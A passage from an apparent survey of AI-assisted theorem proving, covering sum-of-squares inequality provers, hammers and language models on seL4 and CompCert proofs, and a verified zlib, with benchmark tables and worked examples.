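The numerical answer is also only approximate, and a small error can invalidate a proof. The polynomial a² + b² + c² − ab − bc − ca equals 0 when a = b = c. If rounding changed the coefficients of the last three terms from −1 to −1.0001, the polynomial would equal −0.0003 at a = b = c = 1, so it could not be a sum of squares. Many olympiad inequalities have equality cases like this, so a program has to recover the exact fractions.

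The sum-of-squares method is sound but not complete. The polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y² is never negative, because the average of its first three terms is at least their geometric mean, x²y². But Theodore Motzkin showed in the 1960s that it is not a sum of squares of polynomials, so an inequality may be true even if the search finds no such sum.

### A model that guesses the squares

Zuo and colleagues trained a language model to guess the whole decomposition, using over a million synthetic examples. Their system, NSPI, tolerates small errors in the guess. For 5x² + 12xy + 6x + 9y² + 9, the model might propose

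(x + 2.99)² + (2x + 3y)².

This guess is wrong because 2.99² is not 9. A numerical procedure adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error, and another step replaces them with exact rational values, giving (x + 3)² + (2x + 3y)². Lean then checks that the identity holds and that the sum of squares is nonnegative, so a guess that is too far off can lead to a missed proof but not a false one.

NSPI was tested on 522 inequalities with 3 to 10 variables, 420 of them synthetic, with a limit of one hour each. The table gives the share solved for some of the sizes. Maple is a commercial computer algebra system.

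| Variables | Z3 | Maple | Gemini 3 Pro | NSPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 22.6% | 44.1% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 39.0% | 24.7% | 40.3% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 8.2% | 21.3% | 29.5% |
| 8 | 1.7% | 6.7% | 15.0% | 21.7% |

On three-variable problems, the symbolic tools did much better than NSPI, and Z3 took 0.6 seconds on average. NSPI did best on problems with four or more variables, but it solved only 11.7% of the ten-variable problems. It solved 153 of the 522 problems in total, only a few more than Maple. Using Maple for the three-variable problems and NSPI for the others would have solved about 198. NSPI's proofs are easier to trust because Lean checks them, while Maple and Z3 returned only an answer in these tests.

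The results don't include a dedicated semidefinite solver, the standard tool for these problems, so we can't tell how much of NSPI's lead comes from the model's guesses. *Neural Sum-of-Squares* (2025) uses a transformer only to predict which monomials the squares need, and a semidefinite solver finds the weights. In two variables at degree 4, predicting the three monomials x², y² and 1 instead of using all six reduces the number of weights the solver must find from 21 to 6. If the prediction leaves out a necessary monomial, the solver can't find the squares until someone adds it.

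### Rules for some steps, a model for others

Olympiad inequalities often have conditions, fractions and roots, so a sum-of-squares search can't be applied to them directly. *Proving Olympiad Inequalities by Synergizing LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents LIPS, a system that divides proof steps into two types. Scaling steps use a known inequality to replace part of the problem inequality with something larger or smaller. There are finitely many ways to do this, so a program tries them all. Rewriting steps change an expression into an equal one. There are infinitely many ways to do this, so a language model suggests them.

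One of their examples assumes that a, b and c are positive and a² + b² + c² = 1, and asks for a proof that

1/(a² + 2) + 1/(b² + 2) + 1/(c² + 2) ≤ 1/(6ab + c²) + 1/(6bc + a²) + 1/(6ca + b²).

The rule u² + v² ≥ 2uv can be applied in 162 ways, most of which produce a false inequality. For example, replacing a² + 2 with 2√2·a, and doing the same for b and c, makes the left side about 1.84 and the right side 1.29 when a = b = c. LIPS uses symbolic solvers to search for such counterexamples, which eliminates all but six of the 162 ways. These six replace 6ab with 3a² + 3b², and the other products similarly, which makes the right side smaller.

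The model's contribution is to notice that the condition turns 3a² + 3b² + c² into 3 − 2c². Writing x, y and z for the squares of a, b and c, it is now enough to prove that

1/(x + 2) + 1/(y + 2) + 1/(z + 2) ≤ 1/(3 − 2x) + 1/(3 − 2y) + 1/(3 − 2z).

No fraction mixes the variables any more. One way to finish is the tangent-line trick, which LIPS also has as a tactic. For x between 0 and 1, the difference 1/(3 − 2x) − 1/(x + 2) is at least (9/49)(3x − 1), because subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

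(3x − 1)²(6x + 5) / (49(3 − 2x)(x + 2)),

which is never negative. Adding the three bounds gives (9/49)(3x + 3y + 3z − 3), which is 0 because x + y + z = 1.

LIPS proved 76.3% of 161 competition inequalities in Lean, with a limit of 90 minutes each. A group of symbolic solvers settled 59.0% but did not produce human-readable proofs. LIPS used GPT-4o, which proved none of the 161 when it had to write a prose solution and translate it into Lean. LIPS did almost as well with smaller models, so much of its success came from its search and its 96 handwritten scaling tactics. Adding more of these tactics steadily improved the results.

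LIPS's solvers rely on a method whose running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, which also limits the system. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, LIPS solved 71.4% of the problems with three variables and none with ten.

### Small changes that defeated LLM provers

Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Ineq-Comp*, tested whether provers that could prove an inequality could also prove a slightly changed version. They made one set of variants from 75 simple inequalities by copying each with new variable names and multiplying the two copies, or adding them if multiplying might not preserve the inequality. They made another set by changing the variables, for example by squaring each one.

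A person who has proved the original needs one more line for the product:

```lean
theorem seed (a b : ℝ) : 2*a*b ≤ a^2 + b^2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]

theorem doubled (a b x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
    (2*a*b) * (2*x*y) ≤ (a^2 + b^2) * (x^2 + y^2) :=
  mul_le_mul (seed a b) (seed x y) (by positivity) (by positivity)
```

Most of the provers instead relied on `nlinarith`, a tactic that looks for a proof by combining and multiplying known inequalities, and gave it squares as hints. This suits the original inequality, but the product has twice the degree and twice as many variables. A full sum-of-squares search uses 4 monomials for a quadratic in three variables and 28 for the product of two copies.

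Goedel-Prover solved 60% of the 25 originals based on the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, with 3,200 attempts each, but only 4% of the products. Kimina-Prover's score fell from 80% to 44%, and that of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which had learned to split problems into parts, fell from 96% to 84%. Giving models the Lean proof of the original did not remove the difficulty. Fine-tuning Goedel-Prover on about 8,000 proofs of such variants raised its score on the products to 56%, but hardly helped with other kinds of change or with inequalities outside the training data.

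The mathematics wasn't the obstacle. OpenAI's o3 easily split combined problems into their parts when it worked in prose, and several provers described the right strategy in their comments but then wrote Lean code that didn't follow it.

Later systems have probably overcome most of this weakness. The provers in the test were small models that mostly wrote a complete proof in one attempt. A current model in a loop such as h1 can prove the original inequality as a separate lemma, check it in Lean and then multiply. h1 could hardly have done so well on PutnamBench if it often failed to combine two facts it had already proved. Direct evidence would require running current systems on the changed problems. *IneqAgent* (October 2026) tests newer provers and agents on 50 contest inequalities from Zhao and colleagues' collection, but not on the originals and their variants, so it doesn't measure how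 much a small change still matters.

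## Verifying software: hammers and language models on seL4 and CompCert

Engineers who verify software have to prove thousands of theorems about their own code. The proofs can be long, and they depend on definitions, lemmas and tactics that exist only in the project being verified. The code may also be confidential, so its owners may not want to send it to an outside model.

Most of the test problems come from two finished projects, seL4 and CompCert. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Its developers proved in Isabelle that its C code meets a more abstract specification. CompCert is a C compiler, and its developers proved in Rocq that the compiled program behaves like the source program.

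He, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* that the seL4 proof took about 20 person-years and over 100,000 lines, for about 10,000 lines of C. Fang and colleagues estimate that writing the proof took about ten times as much effort as writing the kernel. CompCert's proof took six person-years and has 100,000 lines, according to *Proof Automation with Large Language Models* by Lu, Delaware and Zhang (2024). At the $100,000 per person-year assumed for the textbook formalization, the seL4 proof would have cost about $2 million, or up to $20 per line.

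### A typical seL4 theorem

Many seL4 theorems have the form {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true before the program C runs, Q is true afterwards. One of them is about capabilities, which are tokens that give a program permission to use an object such as a block of memory. It states that if the kernel has no dangling pointers (references to objects that no longer exist), it still has none after swapping two valid capabilities.

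Proofs of this kind usually work backwards. If a program adds 1 to x, and x must be at most 10 afterwards, then x must be at most 9 beforehand. seL4's proofs use a tactic called `wp` that applies this reasoning through a whole program, using lemmas about each kernel operation. The human proof of the swap theorem is three short steps. It unfolds the definition of a swap, which consists mainly of two writes, and then runs `wp` with a lemma about a single write.

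He and colleagues gave this theorem to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Both models recognized the seL4 setting, but they misused `wp` and cited lemmas that don't exist. Several rounds of error messages from Isabelle didn't help. The models mainly lacked knowledge of the project, so an agent that could search its files would probably do better. He and colleagues leave such agents to future work.

### How a hammer works

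Isabelle's hammer, the tool that passes goals to outside symbolic provers, is called Sledgehammer, and Rocq's is called CoqHammer. Lu and colleagues use the theorem n + m = m + n to show what a hammer can do. After induction on n, one of the two remaining goals is

S n + m = m + S n,

where S n is the number after n. The induction hypothesis, n + m = m + n, is available as an assumption. A hammer then goes through four steps:

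1. It selects premises, the library facts that look relevant. This goal needs the definition S n + m = S (n + m) and the lemma S (m + n) = m + S n.
2. It translates the goal, the assumptions and the premises into first-order logic.
3. It runs outside provers, such as Vampire, E and Z3, on the translation. They can rewrite S n + m as S (n + m), then as S (m + n), and finally as m + S n.
4. It rebuilds the proof inside the proof assistant, and the kernel checks it.

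An error in the translation or in an outside prover can therefore only cause a proof to be missed. CoqHammer proves both goals, while Rocq's simple tactic `auto` proves only the one for n = 0. But CoqHammer would not have started the induction, because it doesn't perform induction and the outside provers can't derive it from ordinary first-order axioms, as explained in the section on Vampire.

Higher-order goals, which involve functions or sets as objects, are also difficult. Suppose the goal is to prove that some function g satisfies g(x) = f(f(x)) for every x. A person can write down the function. First-order logic cannot directly state that a function exists, so the translation has to represent functions as elements and add an operation that applies them. The prover can then find g only if the translation also includes a way to build new functions from old ones.

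Premise selection can fail even on easy goals. Fang and colleagues describe a theorem that an interval containing a number is not empty. The project already had the contrapositive as a lemma, but CoqHammer didn't select it and found no proof. When they added the same fact in a slightly different form, CoqHammer selected it and proved the theorem.

### Tree search on seL4

He and colleagues combined a hammer with a language model trained on seL4's proofs. They extracted 181,887 examples from the proofs of 26,081 seL4 theorems. Each example pairs a proof state (the open goals and their assumptions) with the step a person took next. They then trained two small models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, to suggest such steps.

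The tree search works much like GPT-f's, ranking proof states by the model's probabilities. In each round, the program picks up to five promising states, the model writes 128 possible steps for each, and Isabelle runs them. If the search runs out of budget, the program tries Sledgehammer on each of the 16 best states, with a one-minute limit per state.

Symbolic tools also repair steps and remove bad proof states. If the model names a real lemma but uses the wrong tactic, the tools try the lemma with a list of common tactics. If the lemma doesn't exist, they substitute the most similarly spelled names from a list of relevant facts.

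One tool removes bad states by trying random values, and another uses a SAT solver to look for small counterexamples. For example, a step that discards an assumption might leave the goal "2n > n for every whole number n". This is false for n = 0, so searching further from it is pointless. A third tool looks for states that duplicate earlier ones.

One example is a theorem about overflow. With 4-bit signed numbers, 5 + 6 gives −5 instead of 11, and the theorem states that a certain test on the bits detects exactly such cases. The model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicate states, and 52.3% of the remaining states had counterexamples. That left about 27% of the proposed steps worth exploring.

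With the larger model, the system proved 2,167 theorems, or 77.6% of those tested. The smaller model reached 70.4%, and Sledgehammer alone reached 40.3%. The team that built the FVEL benchmark had fine-tuned models to write whole proofs and proved 88 of its 1,077 test theorems, or 8.2%. He and colleagues proved 811 theorems from the same test set. They report this as 89.0% because they excluded theorems that were no longer valid, but it would be 75% of all 1,077.

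The comparison with Sledgehammer slightly favors the new system, because about a fifth of its successful proofs took longer than the two-hour limit stated for every method. Counting only the proofs finished within that limit would give a success rate of about 63%, still far above Sledgehammer's.

The preprint by He and colleagues and the version published in July 2026 at OSDI, a computer systems conference, describe the same work. Both report that the system proves 77.6% of theorems without human help, but the preprint estimates that it saves 71.1% of the effort of writing proofs, while the published paper estimates 79.8%. The published figure gives every theorem equal weight, and nearly all of it comes from the theorems that need no human help, which tend to have short proofs. The human proofs of those theorems account for only 36.2% of the lines, and the system proved only about 20% of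 the theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines. The system therefore saves much less than 79.8% of the work.

### What the parts of the system contribute

He and colleagues also tested a general model, DeepSeek V3.2, on 200 randomly chosen theorems and added the other parts one at a time:

| System | Proved |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek writing whole proofs | 5.5% |
| With tree search | 12.5% |
| With tree search and retrieved lemmas and proof steps | 33.0% |
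| With all of these and Sledgehammer | 52.0% |
| Small trained model, tree search and Sledgehammer | 70.0% |

Training on the project made the most difference. The two small models proved almost nothing before it, even with tree search, but afterwards proved 59.8% and 57.1% of the theorems without Sledgehammer. They were also cheap enough to generate many thousands of steps. Tree search with a general model through a paid API cost about $4.10 per theorem attempted, or roughly $8 per successful proof at a 52% success rate.

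The model initially wrote no valid step for 77 theorems, and repairing its steps led to proofs of 19 of them. Removing false states saved time but did not directly raise the overall success rate.

Local names remained the main problem. On the validation theorems the system failed to prove, 61% of the rejected steps referred to facts, methods or constants that did not exist. Most failed searches got past ten steps before the budget ran out. Sledgehammer proved none of the goals left over from the validation set.

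In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that their system AutoReal, which uses a model with 7 billion parameters, proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (51.7%), with up to 256 attempts each. Each prompt included the lemmas and definitions that the human proof used, which a person starting a new proof would still have to find. On a subset of 105 theorems, the trained model proved 57 with these facts and 24 without them, another sign of how much local facts matter. Because the prompts included these facts, AutoReal's success rate is not comparable with the 77.6%, and a user without them would probably see a lower rate.

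### Strat2Rocq: using the model only once

Fang and colleagues argue that purely symbolic provers are still needed because many makers of safety-critical software are small companies with confidential code and little computing power. Fang's team built Strat2Rocq, which uses a language model in advance to produce lemmas for CoqHammer, so no language model runs when a user proves a new theorem.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces the lemmas by writing a prose proof of a known theorem and generalizing its steps. It then writes a Rocq proof of each one, with up to eight rounds of repair. Rocq checks every proof, so a false lemma can't get into the collection.

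Their main example concerns monoids. A monoid is a set with an associative operation and a neutral element e, such as strings under joining, where e is the empty string. Powers are defined by x⁰ = e and xⁿ⁺¹ = x · xⁿ. The theorem to prove is

x · xⁿ = xⁿ · x.

A person would use induction on n. If the equation holds for n, then x · xⁿ⁺¹ = x · (x · xⁿ) = x · (xⁿ · x) = (x · xⁿ) · x = xⁿ⁺¹ · x. CoqHammer fails because it can't do induction.

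The model had written a proof of a different theorem, that x² = x · x. One of its steps led to the lemma x¹ = x. With this lemma, CoqHammer can prove the theorem without induction:

x · xⁿ = x¹ · xⁿ = x¹⁺ⁿ = xⁿ⁺¹ = xⁿ · x¹ = xⁿ · x.

The second and fourth equalities use the rule for adding exponents, which takes induction to prove but was already in the project. The new lemma is trivial, but it lets CoqHammer treat x as a power and apply the rule.

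Fang and colleagues tested the method on 2,394 theorems from four Rocq projects, including 1,000 from CompCert. CoqHammer proved 880 theorems without the new lemmas and 998 with them, a relative increase of 13.41%. Its success rate rose from 36.8% to 41.7% overall and from 29.3% to 34.5% on CompCert. Human developers had used induction for about 43% of the newly proved theorems.

The lemmas also helped an agent that used both Claude and CoqHammer prove 1,457 theorems instead of 1,401, a 4.00% increase. But on a textbook about verified algorithms, the agent proved ten fewer theorems with the lemmas than without.

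In each test, the lemmas came from other theorems in the same collection of projects, so the results don't show how much lemmas from one project would help with an unrelated one. But a company could mine its own finished proofs for lemmas with a model it runs itself. *A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to tactics. Its system, LLM2Ltac, uses a model to extract reusable tactics from existing proofs and adds them to CoqHammer's search.

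### A plan from the model, details from the hammer

Other systems run the model on each new theorem and use the hammer for the details. An early one was PALM, by Lu and colleagues, who in 2024 examined 520 errors in GPT-3.5's Rocq proofs and found that the overall structure was often right but the details were wrong. In about half of the errors, the model applied a theorem or assumption that didn't fit the goal. For example, Rocq's `apply` tactic can't use the assumption m = n to prove n = m, because the sides are in the wrong order.

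PALM uses rules to fix common errors. If a rule doesn't work, PALM goes back through the proof and tries CoqHammer on earlier goals. On 10,842 Rocq theorems, GPT-3.5 alone proved 3.7% and PALM with GPT-3.5 proved 40.4%. Without the backtracking, PALM proved 6.5%.

These results are better evidence of CoqHammer's ability than of the language model's. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters proved 7 theorems by itself and 3,433 with PALM. The comparison with other provers does not include CoqHammer alone, so we can't tell how many of these theorems needed a language model.

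Quarry, a newer system by Zhang, Di and colleagues (2026), uses the model's plan more deliberately. One example in *Planning to Hammer* is a lemma about graphs. The degree of a point is its number of neighbours. The lemma states that if two different points v and x are not neighbours and both have the largest degree in the graph, n, then the largest degree is still n after x is removed.

The proof idea is short. Removing a point can't increase any degree, so the new maximum is at most n. Since v wasn't a neighbour of x, it still has degree n, so the maximum is at least n. But the human proof in Rocq takes over 25 steps, because it has to connect several definitions.

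CoqHammer can't prove the lemma. GPT-5.2 tried eight times and chose the right plan every time, but Rocq rejected all eight proofs. Each proof cited between two and five lemmas that didn't exist, and seven also contained an inequality that Rocq interpreted as comparing a different type of number.

Quarry prompts the model for several ways to split the theorem into smaller lemmas, and Rocq checks that the lemmas would imply the theorem. Quarry then estimates how hard each lemma would be for CoqHammer and starts with the most promising plan. If CoqHammer can't prove a lemma, Quarry splits it again. For the graph lemma, this produced a tree of 12 subgoals, all of which the system proved. With ten minutes per theorem, Quarry proved 55%, 52% and 16% of the theorems in three Rocq benchmarks, 7 to 13 percentage points more than the strongest alternative.

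### How much the methods overlap

Fang and colleagues' experiments and the seL4 tests allow a comparison of a hammer, a model and the two together. For seL4, the second column is the trained 7-billion-parameter model with tree search but without Sledgehammer:

| Theorems | Hammer alone | Model without hammer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 1,000 theorems | 29.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% |
| All four Rocq projects, 2,394 theorems | 36.8% | 47.1% | 58.5% |
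| seL4 | 40.3% | 59.8% | 77.6% |

On CompCert, the combined agent proved 209 more theorems than CoqHammer alone and 139 more than the agent without CoqHammer. Over all four projects, it proved 521 and 273 more, respectively. CoqHammer and the agent therefore fail on different theorems often enough that combining them is clearly better than using either alone.

Smaller studies support the same conclusion. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) discusses three short proofs that models found in Rocq projects. CoqHammer could also prove two of the theorems, but not the third. In *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026), Ryan, Erfan and colleagues gave six open-weight models one attempt at each of 100 theorems. Together, the models proved 15, including 11 that Rocq's basic tactics could not prove. The study did not test CoqHammer, which might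 have proved some of the 11.

Both methods are cheap to run. Fang and colleagues gave CoqHammer 20 seconds per theorem on an 80-core server. Even if it had used every core for the full time, each proof would have cost about six cents, counting failed attempts, at five cents per core-hour. Their agent combining a language model with CoqHammer used about 10,000 tokens per proof, or about ten cents at an assumed $10 per million tokens. Without CoqHammer, the agent used about 16,000, so the hammer also made the model cheaper to use.

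Privacy is a stronger argument for symbolic provers, but it applies only to hosted models. The two models that He and colleagues trained are small enough to run on a company's own machines. But a small model without training or tools may not be enough, since three of the six models that Ryan and colleagues tested proved nothing.

A hammer also gives more predictable results than a model, although its external provers can show the same instability as other SMT queries. The rebuilt proof normally stays in the project, so nobody has to repeat the search unless the theorem or its context changes. Language models can produce proofs that are harder to maintain. For example, a system by He and colleagues took 29 steps to prove an seL4 lemma that the developers had proved in one line using existing lemmas.

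### Finding an invariant

Language models have a clear advantage when a proof needs an idea that the goal doesn't contain. The standard example is a proof about a loop, which needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after each iteration.

In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) describe a forest with x prey and y predators, whose numbers change at the rates

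x′ = ax − bxy and y′ = dxy − gy.

A forest department can add animals from time to time, but it doesn't know how long it will have to wait between visits. It has to keep both populations above fixed minimums forever.

If x = g/d and y = a/b, both rates are zero and the populations stay constant. If neither population is already too large, the department can therefore add enough animals to reach these values, however long the wait is. The invariant is that each population is between its minimum and its constant value. Once someone has found it, most of the remaining work is algebra that a solver such as Z3 can check.

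KeYmaera X is a prover for software that interacts with physical systems. Kabra and colleagues chose five problems about such software that were beyond the reach of existing automatic tools. KeYmaera X's own automatic search solved none of them, which isn't its typical success rate because the problems were selected this way. An agent based on GPT-5, which wrote proofs for KeYmaera X and learned from the errors, solved all five with a limit of eight runs and $24 of model calls. A human expert had needed three days for one of them.

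A model can also suggest a useful intermediate claim for a goal with no loop. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2025) uses models to split theorems in TLA+, a language for describing distributed systems. One test problem is to prove that x = 26, given whole numbers with 0 < y < x and x + y + xy = 80. The system suggested the claim (x + 1)(y + 1) = 81. Because 0 < y < x, the factors must be 27 and 3, and the symbolic provers completed the proof.

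### A verified zlib

General agents have recently become able to write both a program and its proof. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a 2025 attempt to formalize a paper about concurrent programs with Claude Code. The agent wrote most of the Lean code, but the researcher who directed it thought the work had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. The main reason was a few conceptual mistakes that Lean didn't catch and the agent then built on. By contrast, F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* reports that since late 2025 agents have been able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs.

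In the March 2026 talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) described a larger success, in which a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, into Lean. The new version passed the library's tests. The system then proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, for every compression level and all inputs smaller than one gigabyte.

That theorem would also be true of a program that "compressed" data by leaving it unchanged. Ruling this out requires the library's tests and its other proofs, which are about the compression format.

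kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an independent test of the library. A Claude agent ran over 105 million automatically generated inputs through it and found no memory errors in the library's own code. Lean's type system deserves some of the credit for this, since it prevents many memory errors before anyone proves a theorem.

The agent did find two bugs. One was in the part of the library that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file could list an enormous size for its contents, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

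The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which the proofs assume to be correct. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. Computers usually store such sizes as 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and could then write far more data than would fit. Similarly, when researchers tested CompCert with randomly generated C programs in 2011, they found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes.
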